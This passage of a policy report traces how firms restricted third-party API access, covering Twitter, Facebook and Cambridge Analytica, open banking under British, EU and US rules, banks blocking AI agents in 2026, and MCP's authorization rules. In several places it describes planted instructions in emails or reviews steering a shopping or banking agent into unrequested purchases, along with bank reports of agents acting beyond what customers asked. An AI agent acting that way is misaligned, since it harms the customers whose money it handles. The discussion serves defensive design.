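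*On the demise of basic authentication* (Singletary, 2010) announced Twitter's final shutdown of the method on 31 August, almost four years after the API opened and three years after the first draft of OAuth. Twitter had known the solution for most of that time, but switching was difficult because thousands of programs relied on the old method, and Twitter admitted that OAuth made its API significantly harder to work with. One hobbyist complained that the notice arrived two days after the change.

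People could still approve a malicious app through OAuth. In 2010, the security company F-Secure found a Twitter app called "Lady Gaga photos" that used the permission people gave it to post spam from their accounts. But users could withdraw that permission without changing their passwords.

### What Facebook apps could read

Facebook launched its Graph API in April 2010 to let outside developers build games, quizzes and other apps using data from people's profiles. The fullest account of how this worked is the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019). Its claims remain allegations because Facebook settled without a trial.

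A person who installed a quiz saw a screen listing the data that the app wanted. If they agreed, Facebook could also send the app data about their friends. The friends saw no screen and might never have heard of the quiz. An app could request 30 kinds of information about each of them, including:

- birthday, home town and current city
- photos, videos and status updates
- places where they had checked in
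- relationship details
- work and education history
- religion and political views

Facebook shared nearly all of this by default, although people had to choose to share their religious and political views. To stop the sharing, a friend had to find a setting on a page about apps, separate from the main privacy page, and very few did. Someone who had limited their posts to friends could reasonably think that no company would receive them.

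Apps could only read this information, but they had access to most of a profile for years, and more than a million developers could get that access without the friends' approval. A firm can therefore cause serious harm by giving outside software even read-only access.

The case also shows a problem with the right to send an agent. Facebook's users were entitled to look at their friends' photos, so on a simple reading of the delegation principle, they could have sent software to look at the photos on their behalf. Pattison and colleagues avoid that result by accepting other people's privacy as a reason for restrictions. Facebook eventually took the same position, writing in an internal document from 2013 that users "should not be able to act as a proxy" for friends who had shown no interest in an app. An AI agent that reads someone's email or work chat raises the same problem, because most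 of the messages are from other people.

### Growth and the delay in closing access

Apps gave people more reasons to use Facebook, and nearly all of its income came from advertising to them. As Anderson's account of software platforms would predict, Facebook made its platform easy for developers to use. The Department of Justice alleged that developers generally only had to tick a box agreeing to the rules. An automated tool checked that each app linked to a privacy policy, but nobody checked what the policy contained. A Facebook vice-president later acknowledged that the company had emphasised growth for many years.

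By August 2013, Facebook had decided to end apps' access to friends' data. An audit the next month found that one app had made more than 450 million requests in 30 days, about 33 for each of its monthly users. "We are giving out a lot here for no obvious reason," an employee wrote. In October, senior managers noted that apps were widely misusing the permissions.

Money still affected who kept access. At one point in 2013, Facebook considered cutting off apps that spent less than $250,000 on mobile advertising and asking those that spent more to confirm that they needed the data, even though ad spending is a poor guide to whether a developer will protect people's photos.

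Facebook announced in April 2014 that it would end apps' access to data about users' friends, but it let existing apps keep that access for another year. More than two dozen favoured developers kept some access after that, a few of them until June 2018.

### Cambridge Analytica

Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at Cambridge University, already had a Facebook app, so during the extra year it could keep collecting data about its users' friends when a new app couldn't. The FTC alleged that this made the app much more attractive to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm.

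Kogan's app asked people to take a personality survey. According to the FTC's complaint (2019), about 250,000 to 270,000 people used the app, and it collected data about 50 to 65 million of their friends, or roughly 200 per user. The FTC alleged that the project used the data to produce personality scores and matched them with American voter records so that Cambridge Analytica could target political advertising. An immediate cut-off in April 2014 would probably have prevented most of this.

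The project ended around May 2015, and news outlets first reported it that December, according to Quimbee's *In the Matter of Alexsandr Kogan and Alexander Nix*. It became a worldwide scandal only in March 2018, after a former employee spoke to the press. Facebook then investigated what other developers had done, but its records were so poor that it couldn't tell where most of the data had gone.

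In July 2019, the FTC announced a $5 billion penalty against Facebook. InfoBytes (2019) reported that the commissioners had approved it by three votes to two and that it was almost 20 times larger than any earlier privacy or data security penalty worldwide. Still, the penalty equaled only about 33 days of Facebook's 2018 revenue. The government could seek civil penalties because it accused Facebook of violating a 2012 order about its privacy promises. A firm under no such order might have faced a much smaller penalty.

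Facebook bore a substantial cost, but not until nine years after it opened the API. An executive deciding in 2010 how much data to share would probably have given such a distant cost little weight.

### How long safeguards took

In October 2018, Google disclosed that a flaw in an API for its social network, Google+, had let apps read profile details that users had not made public. Google had found and fixed the flaw that March. It said it had no evidence of misuse, but it kept the API's logs for only two weeks, so it couldn't tell which users the flaw had affected. An update in November introduced another flaw, which exposed the data of more than 52 million users, and Google moved up the date for closing the network to consumers.

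| Service | API opened | First known problem | Access tightened | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter (passwords) | September 2006 | By September 2007, OAuth's designers were warning against password sharing | August 2010 | None known |
| Facebook (friends' data) | April 2010 | FTC objections settled in 2012; managers noted wide misuse in October 2013 | April 2015 for most apps; June 2018 for the last exceptions | $5 billion in July 2019 |
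| Google+ (private profile data) | September 2011 | Google found a flaw in March 2018 | March 2018; network closed to consumers in April 2019 | No regulator's fine known |

Twitter took almost four years to replace passwords, and Facebook took five to close most access to friends' data. In both cases, most of the delay came after people inside the company understood the problem. Google fixed its flaw quickly once it knew, but monitoring had missed the flaw for years.

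An API is harder to restrict once people use it. A narrow permission set before launch is slightly inconvenient for developers, but the same restriction introduced five years later breaks working software and annoys the people who rely on it. Shops that give agents broad access now could face this problem even if better standards arrive next year.

### Closing APIs for money

Later restrictions show that firms can act faster when they want to. According to Nordic APIs, almost any developer could use Twitter's API in its early years to read what people had published. Twitter later limited apps that competed with its own, and in 2023 it ended most free access, pricing out many developers. The discussion site Reddit announced in April 2023 that it would charge for heavy use of its API, and began charging in July. Apollo, a popular app for reading Reddit, closed because its developer expected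 fees of about $20 million a year.

Reddit's chief executive objected to giving its data free to some of the world's largest companies, which were using it to train AI. To address this commercial complaint, Reddit began charging for access less than three months after announcing that it would. Facebook had given existing apps a year to stop collecting data about people who hadn't agreed to it. The technical work differed, but Reddit's speed suggests that Facebook's delay was largely a choice.

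The same pressure has reached business software. In 2025, Slack, Salesforce's workplace chat service, stopped outside tools from copying messages in bulk. It also set rate limits on apps from outside Salesforce's marketplace and barred them from storing messages for long. Andrusko (2025), in *The API Battleground*, sees this as the start of a wider trend of firms keeping access open but making it expensive. Andrusko invests in start-ups that need such data and so has reason to object. Slack's limits might also protect customers, since outside apps can't leak old messages they haven't stored.

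This history partly supports the view that firms will keep control. Twitter had opened its API early and widely, and could still close it. But developers may not accept such a decision. Andrusko advises start-ups, among other options, to use software that works through a site's ordinary pages as a person would. Outsiders used eBay and Twitter this way before either had an API.

### API adoption, company value and data breaches

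A few famous cases can't show how risky it is for a typical firm to open an API. *The Paradox of Openness* (Benzell, Lagarda and colleagues, 2019) compared announced hacks at 123 listed companies before and after each began using APIs, allowing for changes from year to year. All the companies used the same API management provider.

In the three years after a company adopted APIs, its monthly chance of being hacked was an estimated 1.2 percentage points higher, which amounts to one extra hack a year for every seven companies. The estimate is shaky, because the data contain only 65 hacks and a result this strong would appear by chance between 5% and 10% of the time if APIs made no difference. The number of records exposed also rose by an estimated 17.6%, but the researchers had to guess the size of some breaches.

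Companies that devoted more of their API traffic to testing suffered fewer hacks, though they may also have been more careful in other ways. Testing more than doubled in the year after a hack. Facebook likewise tightened enforcement after the scandal.

A 2023 study by Benzell and colleagues covered 4,647 listed American companies, 177 of which had public APIs. It found that the adopters' market value grew 38.7% more than that of similar companies between 2007 and 2020. The gain was 12.9% after two years. APIs that companies used only internally had no clear effect, which suggests that outside developers created much of the value.

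Companies that expect to grow may be more likely to open an API, so the API may not have caused all of the difference. The researchers tried to rule this out by comparing adopters with combinations of other companies that had been growing in the same way, and still found a large gain. Two companies that sell API tools, MuleSoft and Apigee, partly funded the work.

Its findings on security are weaker than its summary suggests. The introduction reports a significant rise in hacks after companies open APIs, but the detailed results don't show one:

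| Type of breach | Odds in the two years after opening, compared with otherwise | Events | Clear effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any breach | 1.09 times | 221 | No |
| Malicious hack | 0.85 times | 63 | No |
| Malicious insider | 6.85 times | 44 | Yes |

The insider category includes outsiders who use stolen credentials, such as API keys, so a real link is plausible. But 44 events is a small sample, and the researchers tested several types of breach, so one striking result is more likely to appear by chance. Together, the two studies give some reason to think that public APIs raise the risk of a breach, but they don't reliably show by how much.

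Benzell and colleagues conclude that the gains in company value "swamp" the losses from breaches. That may be true for shareholders, but a company's market value leaves out most of the harm to its users, which is the kind of loss the race argument is about.

The hack figures also leave out failures like the one at Facebook. Kogan's app got the data through an API that Facebook had designed to provide it, so no break-in was involved.

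### Quiet successes

The table of delays covers cases where things went wrong, which are easier to remember than APIs that work, so it doesn't show how long safeguards usually take. eBay's API has run since 2000, and half of the company's business-to-consumer sales, more than $20 billion a year, have come through APIs, an eBay manager said in Increment's *Gail Frederick*. Salesforce also built a lasting business on its API. Benzell and colleagues found 3,402 public APIs with at least 15 followers in a single online directory, and only a handful became notorious.

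However, some APIs with no reported problems may have failed without anyone noticing, particularly at smaller firms with weaker records. Facebook couldn't trace its data and Google had deleted its logs, even though both were among the richest technology companies in the world.

In the successful cases, the business that chose the outside software would usually be the one harmed if it caused trouble, and that business could complain or leave. An eBay seller's tool mostly handled that seller's own listings, and a Salesforce customer connected its own business records. Facebook's apps, by contrast, exposed data about users' friends, who hadn't chosen the apps. Agents that buy groceries are more like the eBay tools, as long as they can't see much about anyone but the user.

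Flickr is the best evidence that a firm can open an API widely and still limit each app's access. It gave each app a separate token before OAuth existed. Users chose how much access to allow and could revoke one app's access without affecting the others, as Messina describes. Developers still built on it. When Benzell and colleagues mapped which APIs appeared together in apps, Flickr ranked among the five most connected, alongside Google Maps, Twitter, YouTube and Facebook.

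Messaging services charged for each use. Twilio, for example, charges developers for every text message their programs send through its API. At one cent per message, a million texts from a faulty program would cost its owner $10,000, so the owner has a good reason to set a limit. By contrast, the developer of the "Lady Gaga photos" app paid Twitter nothing for the app's spam. Charging for use doesn't stop a thief from running up someone else's bill with a stolen key, but the victim will probably notice the unexpected charges.

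## What open banking shows about access to customer accounts

In open banking, a bank lets another company see a customer's account, or make payments from it, with the customer's permission. Britain's largest banks opened their APIs because a regulator ordered them to, whereas Facebook and Twitter chose to open theirs. The European Union also made open banking compulsory, while in the United States it grew mostly through private deals. Comparing these places gives some idea of whether safeguards arrive sooner when the law requires access or when it is left to the market.

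### Logging in as the customer

Suppose a budgeting app in 2012 wanted to show someone's spending at three banks. The banks had no API for this, so the app asked for all three usernames and passwords. Software then logged in as the customer and copied the transactions from the customer's pages, a practice called screen scraping. A data aggregator, a company that collects customers' bank data with their permission and passes it to other apps, usually did the scraping. It kept the passwords so it could log in again the next night.

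Apps used screen scraping because the alternatives were worse. A payment app could check that a customer owned an account by sending two deposits of a few cents and asking for the exact amounts, but that took days, whereas logging in with the customer's password took seconds.

The banks objected that a customer's password let an aggregator move money as well as view account information, and that a thief who broke into one aggregator could get into accounts at hundreds of banks. In his 2016 letter to shareholders, JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, complained that outside companies took far more information than they needed and often kept taking it for years after the customer had stopped using the service. Some customers sued Plaid, the best-known American aggregator, accusing it of collecting more data than apps needed and of using login screens that resembled the banks' own. Plaid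 denied wrongdoing but paid $58 million to settle.

Banks also had a commercial reason to dislike scraping. A customer's transactions show what they pay for a loan, and a rival can use that to offer a cheaper one.

People who give an AI agent their bank password today are doing what budgeting app users did in 2012. The large difference is that the app's software read the same few pages every night, while an agent chooses what to click as it goes along.

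### The British order

In 2016, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) concluded that the big banks did not have to compete hard enough for customers. In February 2017 it ordered the nine largest providers of current accounts to build APIs to a common standard and to pay for a new body, now called Open Banking Limited, to write that standard.

The British standard builds on OAuth, so a customer approves each app with the bank and never gives the app a password. The main addition is that a regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, must first approve the company behind the app. The company's software uses a digital certificate to identify the company to the bank.

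The nine banks had 11 months to comply with the CMA's order. Four were ready by the deadline of 13 January 2018, and the other five got more time. The CMA declared the whole programme complete only in September 2024, more than seven years after the order.

Customers also adopted open banking slowly. It reached its first million British users in January 2020, two years after launch. By July 2025 it had more than 15 million, according to Open Banking Limited. If agents follow a similar path, the small sales that retailers make through them today are a poor basis for predicting sales in five years.

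### The European directive

The EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), adopted in November 2015, applied to nearly every bank in the union. It created one licence for account information services, which may read a customer's payment accounts, and another for payment initiation services, which may start payments from them. A licensed company doesn't need a contract with the bank, and the bank can't charge it for the access the directive requires.

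The directive left the details to technical rules that took effect on 14 September 2019. Several of those rules address problems that shops now have with agents.

Strong customer authentication requires two of three kinds of proof: something the customer knows, such as a password; something the customer has, such as a phone; and something the customer is, such as a fingerprint. Approval for an online payment must also be tied to the exact amount and payee, so it becomes void if software changes either afterwards.

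There is also a limit on how often an app may request account data. It may do so as often as the customer wants while the customer is using it, but otherwise only four times in 24 hours unless the bank agrees to more. Because the rule treats these cases separately, regulators did not have to find one number that suited both a waiting customer and a background task.

Regulators had more trouble deciding how long a permission should last. At first, customers had to authenticate again every 90 days or the app lost access. App makers complained that they lost customers who had simply ignored the request. The EU extended the period to 180 days in 2023, and Britain let the app itself ask customers to reconfirm. Short permissions limit the damage from forgotten connections but also cut off connections that people still want.

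### The dispute over scraping as a fallback

The most heated argument was over what should happen when a bank's new interface failed. Fintech companies, which offer financial services through software, wanted to keep the right to use the customer's ordinary web page because they suspected that banks would otherwise build poor interfaces on purpose. The European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafted the technical rules, opposed making this fallback compulsory, but the European Commission, which had the final say on the draft, insisted on it.

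Under the compromise of November 2017, a bank could either let licensed companies in through its customer website, as long as they identified themselves, or build a dedicated interface. A bank that built an interface had to keep the website route ready as a fallback. A company could presume that the interface was down if five requests in a row went unanswered for 30 seconds each.

A national regulator could exempt a bank from the fallback if, among other conditions, the bank's interface performed as well as its website and companies had used the interface widely for at least three months. This gave banks that wanted to close their websites to outside software a reason to build a good interface.

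No such rule applies to retailers, so Amazon can block browser agents without offering them another means of access. A law could require shops to have a working interface for agents before blocking browser agents, but building or renting one would burden a small shop much more than a bank.

### Who refunds an unauthorized payment first

Suppose a customer finds a €400 payment that they never approved, made through a licensed payment app. Under PSD2, the bank must normally refund the €400 by the end of the next business day, even if the app caused the problem. The bank then claims the money from the app's company if that company was at fault. The company has to prove that its part of the payment worked properly.

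The customer doesn't have to find out whether the bank or the payment initiation service made the mistake. The bank has some protection too, since a payment initiation service must carry insurance or a comparable guarantee before it gets a licence. A customer who acted fraudulently or with gross negligence can lose the right to a refund.

PSD2 moves most of the loss from an unauthorized payment off the customer. This raises b, the firm's own share of the loss in the race argument, for the two companies that can prevent that loss. The rule helps less if the customer approved the payment but the software chose badly, because that payment probably doesn't count as unauthorized.

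### How well compulsory access worked

| | Law or order | First working interfaces | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | February 2017 | January 2018, at four of nine banks | Full programme finished in September 2024 |
| EU | November 2015 | September 2019 deadline | Disputes over quality continue |
| United States | July 2010; detailed rule in October 2024 | Private APIs from about 2017 | A court has blocked the rule |

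Britain moved faster partly because its order covered nine banks and required them to fund a single standard, while the EU's rules covered thousands of banks and let them choose among several. In June 2020, nine months after the deadline, the European Banking Authority published an opinion on the obstacles banks were still creating, such as extra steps before a customer could consent. A platform required to admit AI agents could obstruct them in similar ways.

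A study for the European Commission estimated the one-off cost of the EU's interfaces at about €2.2 billion. Open banking interfaces have become fairly dependable, at least in Britain, where Open Banking Limited reports average availability above 99%. But 99% would still allow about seven hours of downtime a month, which is less of a problem for a budgeting app than for someone paying at a till.

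Fraud in open banking is difficult to judge because European statistics seldom separate payments that start in a third party's app from other payments. The statistics do provide some evidence that strong authentication reduces fraud. In a joint 2024 report, the EBA and the European Central Bank found that card fraud rates were about ten times higher when the other party to the payment was outside the European Economic Area, where strong authentication may not apply. Cross-border payments may be riskier for other reasons, so authentication probably doesn't account for the whole difference.

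The broadest evidence on competition comes from *Customer Data Access and Fintech Entry* (Babina, Bahaj, Buchak and colleagues, 2025), which found that 49 countries had adopted open banking policies and that investment in fintech companies rose after adoption. Countries whose people already trusted fintech companies were more likely to adopt the policies, so some of the increase might have happened anyway. The paper also has more direct evidence from Britain, where people used open banking to get financial advice and credit, and small businesses used it to borrow from new fintech lenders.

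In their model, some people could also be worse off. If good borrowers share their data to get cheaper loans, a lender may suspect that anyone who refuses is a bad credit risk and charge them more, even if they refused for the sake of privacy.

British and European banks lost the power to refuse licensed companies access to customer accounts. The process that followed was slow and quarrelsome, but it led to no known disaster on the scale of Facebook's. This is evidence against the idea that access is orderly only when firms control it, though it doesn't establish whether compulsory access was safe.

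### The EU's replacement rules

In June 2023, the Commission proposed to replace PSD2 with a third directive and a Payment Services Regulation, which would apply directly in every member state. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states reached a provisional agreement on 27 November 2025. The regulation has a transition period of more than a year after formal adoption, so PSD2's rules still govern access.

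The proposal drew on the disputes over PSD2. Most banks would need a dedicated interface but would no longer have to maintain a permanent fallback. The regulation would list obstacles that banks may not create. Banks would also have to give customers a dashboard where they could see which companies have access and withdraw it. A customer who had linked several AI agents to an account could use such a dashboard to find any they had forgotten.

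### The American route

American banks and aggregators fought over scraping for years before they began to replace it. In 2017, JPMorgan agreed to let Intuit, which makes accounting and budgeting software, get customers' data through an API instead of logging in with their passwords. JPMorgan signed a similar agreement with Plaid the next year, and other large banks made their own deals. The market therefore produced a safer method without a government order, but the change was slow. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) estimated that scraping still made up about half of aggregators' access attempts in 2022.

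Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, passed in 2010, gives consumers a right to their financial data, but the CFPB did not finish the implementing rule until October 2024. Under that rule, banks would have to provide a free interface that did not rely on the customer's password and that properly answered at least 99.5% of requests. An app could collect only the data it reasonably needed, and the customer would have to renew its permission every year. The rule covered reading data and gave nobody a right to move money.

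Banks immediately challenged the rule in court, led by the Bank Policy Institute, Forcht Bank and the Kentucky Bankers Association, according to Steptoe's *CFPB publishes advance notice of proposed rulemaking*. The CFPB then sided with the banks under the new administration. A federal court granted a stay on 29 July 2025. The CFPB gave notice on 22 August that it was reopening the rule, according to regreport.info's *Bureau eyes new proposal on ‘open banking’* (2025). In October, the court barred the CFPB from enforcing the rule until the bureau had finished reconsidering it. The largest banks would otherwise have had to comply from April 2026.

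### JPMorgan's fees

In July 2025, before the open banking rule had been rewritten, JPMorgan sent aggregators a list of prices for customers' data. Forbes reported that Plaid's bill could reach $300 million a year, more than three-quarters of its revenue in 2024.

JPMorgan argued that aggregators were overloading its systems. According to an internal memo that CNBC described, they made 1.89 billion requests in June 2025, and customers had started only 13% of them. These figures clearly helped JPMorgan's case, and a budgeting app has to update in the background to be useful. But if the figures are roughly right, the European limit of four background requests a day would have addressed the problem more directly than charging aggregators large fees.

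JPMorgan and Plaid announced a new agreement in September 2025 that included an undisclosed fee. By November, the bank had contracts with the aggregators behind more than 95% of the requests for its customers' data, CNBC reported. Once a bank with enough customers named a price, the dispute took four months to settle. A small aggregator would have had much less bargaining power, so a ban on fees helps small companies most.

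### The rewrite of Section 1033

The CFPB considered skipping public comment on its new open banking rule but reportedly decided against it, according to Cooley's *Reports Suggest CFPB Plans Full Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking for Open Banking Rewrite*. In August 2026, the CFPB sent a proposal to the White House office that reviews major regulations. PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center* (2026) reported that the agency was moving to lift the ban on data-access fees.

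The review ordinarily takes up to 90 days, according to Consumer Finance Monitor, and the proposal stays private until the review ends. It seems not to have been published by early December. Publication would only begin a period of public comment, and *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle* (Berry, 2026) reports that experts expected either the banks or the fintech companies to sue, depending on the fees.

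Another part of the rewrite, the question of who may act as a consumer's representative, may matter more for agents. The CFPB asked about this in 2025, along with fees, security and liability, according to American Banker's *CFPB revamps 1033 open banking rule with new focus on fees*. The Dodd-Frank Act defines a consumer as an individual or "an agent, trustee, or representative" acting for one. Congress presumably meant human agents, such as someone with a power of attorney. If the CFPB reads the phrase narrowly, even a budgeting app might have no right to the data. A broad reading could cover a company whose AI agent reads a customer's balance, but it still wouldn't cover payments the agent makes, such as rent.

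### Banks shut out AI agents

In October 2026, while that rule was under review, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, for Axios, that large American banks were finding outside AI agents in customers' accounts. As before, customers had usually shared their logins, which most banks' terms forbid. Some agents had contacted call centres, and some seemed to attempt things the customer had not asked for.

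That last claim rests on unnamed sources, and many of the banks can't tell whether a customer directed an agent's actions. Morgan Stanley blocks outside agents, though a spokesperson told Mills that the bank had not seen any rogue agents on its platforms.

Other firms announced restrictions within days of each other:

| Firm | Policy on outside agents in October 2026 | Related plans |
|---|---|---|
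| JPMorgan | No access to customers' accounts for now | Building protective tools and its own cash-management product |
| Citigroup | No logging in and no transactions | Some open banking companies keep read-only access |
| Bank of America | Limits on access to deposits; a person should approve money leaving | Writing liability rules with agent developers |
| Charles Schwab | Blocks unauthorized agents | Introducing its own assistant, Charley |

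Dimon set out JPMorgan's position on 13 October, according to Faridi's *JPMorgan Chase Restricts External AI Agents From Directly Accessing Customer Bank Accounts* (2026). "We're not going to allow just any outside agent to come in," he said, as quoted in Dunya News' *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (2026). PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reports that the banks still let authorized connectors read balances through read-only connections.

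Banks have so far detected and blocked few agents. Schwab has tens of millions of accounts but blocks Muse only dozens of times a week, according to PYMNTS. Schwab's chief executive, Richard Wurster, said the total was "not many" because people weren't using agents that way in their financial lives. The count may miss agents that run in customers' own browsers, but it doesn't suggest that many customers are demanding access.

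### Idle deposits

The banks have a financial reason for caution as well as a security one. The average American current account pays 0.1% interest. Someone with $10,000 in it earns $10 a year, and could earn $400 in an account that paid 4%. Most people never get round to moving the money, but an agent could do it every payday.

*Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports an estimate by Apollo's chief economist of what this might cost. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest. Paying 3% on them would cost $47 billion a year, close to half of the three banks' combined earnings. The estimate is closer to an upper limit than a forecast because it assumes the banks would have to pay interest on every dollar, including money customers need for next week's bills.

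Like Amazon with its advertising, these banks would lose income by admitting agents even if every safeguard worked, so G, the extra profit from opening early, is probably negative. JPMorgan's own cash-management product, like Amazon's Alexa for Shopping, gives customers some of the convenience of an agent without letting an outsider choose where the money goes.

Yang reports in *How Smaller Banks Are Giving Agents Access to Accounts* that some smaller banks are giving agents access while JPMorgan restricts them. Smaller banks risk less by opening access and can gain more customers. This fits the race argument, in which small firms open first and large ones follow if customers leave. But moving a bank account takes effort, so the large banks may be able to wait for years.

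American regulators have privately welcomed the restrictions, according to Albu, though officials think the law on authorization and liability may need clarifying. But in December, PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported that regulators were examining whether banks' policies on liability for agents were unfair. Lawyers also expect court cases, according to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*.

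### Known firms and fixed software

Open banking's licensing system would suit AI agents fairly well. A company such as Meta or OpenAI could register, carry insurance and identify its software with a certificate, and shops and banks could then refuse software without a certificate. In Europe, a company whose agent read payment accounts or started payments would probably already need a PSD2 licence. The order of refunds could also work for agents, because customers can't investigate an agent any more easily than they can investigate a payment app.

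A bank can infer less from a licence when the licensed company runs an AI agent rather than a budgeting app. A regulator that approves a budgeting app can find out what the app does, and the app will keep doing much the same thing. An agent may use a function it has never used before because a customer phrased a request differently or a stranger planted an instruction in an email. The regulator would therefore be approving the company and its controls while knowing much less about what the software will do.

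Most open banking connections are also read-only, and a budgeting app that misreads a balance does limited harm. For payments, strong authentication shows the customer the exact amount and payee before they approve. An agent can prepare such a payment and leave the customer to approve it with a fingerprint. But if the customer has given the agent their password and access to their text messages, it may be able to supply both the password and the texted code itself, and the bank would receive a fully authenticated payment that no person had checked.

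Britain has tried something closer to what agents need. In 2021, the CMA told the nine banks to support variable recurring payments for moving money between a customer's own accounts. The customer authenticates once and sets a maximum for each payment and for each period, and the app can then move money within those limits without asking again. Walmart's spending limit works in a similar way, but Walmart did not state the period it covers.

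These transfers worry American banks, but Britain's largest banks have to allow them free of charge. The danger is small because the money can only go to another account in the customer's name. An agent under the same restriction could keep moving money to whichever of the customer's accounts paid the best interest rate, but a planted instruction could not make it pay a stranger.

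## Whether authorization and rate limits for agents are keeping up

European banks had almost four years between the adoption of PSD2 and the deadline for its technical rules. The people who write standards for AI agents have had no such lead time, and they drew up the rules for MCP, the widely used standard for connecting agents to services, while developers were already building on it.

### MCP's rules and its growth

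Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* announced the standard (MCP) on 25 November 2024. A firm that offers functions to agents through MCP runs an MCP server, a program that lists the functions and carries out agents' requests. At first, Anthropic's apps supported only servers on the user's computer, and the company promised to release tools for internet servers later. The first version of MCP therefore did not require a login for internet servers.

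The table lists each revision of the authorization rules with the monthly downloads of MCP's TypeScript kit, one of the two main kits for developers. The download figures come from *The Complete Guide to Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025), which its publisher updated in November 2026. They overstate the number of users because automated systems download the same kit repeatedly, but they give a fair idea of the growth.

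| Date | Change to the authorization rules | Monthly downloads |
|---|---|---|
| 25 November 2024 | None yet | 13,822 |
| 26 March 2025 | First rules, based on OAuth | 4.2 million (April) |
| 18 June 2025 | An app must name the server it wants a token for | 20.9 million (May) |
| 25 November 2025 | Apps can request permissions step by step; a safer way for unknown apps to identify themselves | 35.0 million |
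| 28 July 2026 | Tighter checks on sign-in services; the older registration method deprecated | 202.8 million |

MCP's maintainers published the first authorization rules four months after launch. That was quick compared with Twitter, which took almost four years to replace passwords. MCP had about 4 million monthly downloads when the rules came out and 295.6 million by October 2026.

The Model Context Protocol's maintainers were slower to correct a weak part of its authorization rules. The March 2025 version recommended dynamic client registration, which lets any program register itself with a service automatically. The July change list (Model Context Protocol, 2026) deprecates this method, but monthly downloads had grown 48-fold by then. Services can still use it, because the maintainers give at least twelve months' notice before removing anything.

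The number of servers is also growing fast. The project's official registry had nearly 2,000 entries in November 2025, according to Model Context Protocol's *One Year of MCP* (2025), and listed 64,935 servers a year later. About 70% of those first appeared after July 2026. Many may be hobby projects, and a listing doesn't mean a firm has opened its customers' accounts to agents.

The largest gap concerns agents that act while the customer is away. According to its August 2026 roadmap, Model Context Protocol's authorization is built around "a person approving access in a browser". An agent that reorders milk every Thursday can reuse a permission from months earlier, but the shop has no standard proof of which agent is using it. The maintainers have made this a priority but haven't finished the work.

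### One authorized call

Suppose the customer asks a new agent to reorder the usual milk, sourdough and detergent for less than $60, and the shop runs an MCP server. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out the current procedure, which is optional under MCP but which this shop follows.

The agent has to find the shop's server, often because the customer pastes its address into the agent's app. The app sends the server a request without a token. The server refuses the request and points the app to a document, which the shop must provide, naming the shop's sign-in service. But this procedure can't establish that the address belongs to the real shop, so a customer who pastes in a lookalike address could complete every step correctly and still connect the agent to a thief's server.

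The app then registers so that the sign-in service can show the customer which app is requesting access. With dynamic registration, the app describes itself, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) blog post on client registration warns that a malicious program could call itself Claude Desktop on the consent screen. Under the method MCP now prefers, the app's identifier is a web address, and the sign-in service fetches the app's details from there. An attacker who copies Anthropic's name still can't publish a file on Anthropic's website.

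This protects web apps better than programs on the customer's own computer, where one program can pose as another. The maintainers have proposed signed statements from an app's maker as an optional extra. The preferred method, set out in Parecki and Smith's *OAuth Client ID Metadata Document*, was still a draft in July 2026, eight months after MCP began to favour it. Even when an app can prove its name, the shop learns only who made it. A British bank can check the company behind an unfamiliar app against a regulator's register, while a shop has to make its own judgement about an unfamiliar agent.

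Next, the customer signs in and consents to a scope. The server should specify which scope a request needs, and the app should ask for no more. If the server specifies none, the app requests every scope that the shop lists. The Model Context Protocol (2025) rules from November explain that general-purpose apps usually have too little information about a service to choose scopes, so the sign-in service and the customer make the choice. This is harmless if the shop lists only basic scopes, as it is meant to, but if it lists every scope, a customer in a hurry will probably approve them all.

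An agent can request more permissions later, but they tend to accumulate. Under the rules, an app that requests an extra scope should also request all its earlier ones again so that it doesn't lose them, and the procedure has no step for dropping scopes. An agent that once needed to change a delivery address therefore keeps that permission when it goes back to buying milk.

The shop also decides how finely to divide its scopes, and MCP doesn't set a minimum. It might offer one scope for reading the cart and another for placing orders, or a single scope called "account" that covers both.

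Even a careful developer may not be able to find the narrowest scope. Under MCP, servers are supposed to allow for hierarchies, in which a broad scope includes a narrower one, but real scopes may only partly overlap. For example, an "orders" scope and a "deliveries" scope might both let an agent read a delivery time, but each might also allow something the other doesn't, so neither is clearly narrower. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examines how well such hierarchies describe the scopes of 517 Google APIs. Google's documentation often lists several scopes for the same function, and developers have to pick one.

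A more serious omission is the purpose of the permission. The customer asked for three items under $60, but the token records only that the agent may place orders. If a planted review leads the agent to buy a gift card, the purchase is within the token's scope. A 2023 OAuth extension lets an app request permission for a specific action, such as paying a stated amount to a stated payee, but MCP's core rules don't include it.

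Once the customer agrees, the sign-in service sends the app a one-time code, which the app exchanges for an access token. The app must prove that it started the request, so a thief who intercepts the code can't use it. Since June 2025, the app has also had to name the server it wants the token for. Servers must reject tokens issued for any other server, so a token for a recipe site can't be used at the supermarket.

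The token isn't tied as firmly to the agent, so anyone who holds it can use it. A method called DPoP would make the app prove with each request that it holds a secret key, but the August roadmap still lists finishing it as future work. Until then, the main protection against theft is a short lifetime, and the November 2025 rules recommend "short-lived" tokens without saying how short.

The agent can now order by sending the token with every request. The server checks that the token is valid and covers the action, and it can also pause to ask for confirmation. For instance, the database company Supabase wants customers to confirm the cost of a new project before an agent creates it, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog. But the agent's app relays both the question and the answer, so the server has to trust the app to ask a person.

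A customer who switches to another agent may want to revoke the old one's permission. MCP's authorization page sets no procedure for this. OAuth has had a standard way to cancel a token since 2013, but each shop decides whether to give customers a cancel button or a list of the agents they have admitted. Depending on how the shop checks tokens, a cancelled token may keep working until it expires.

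### What scans of live servers found

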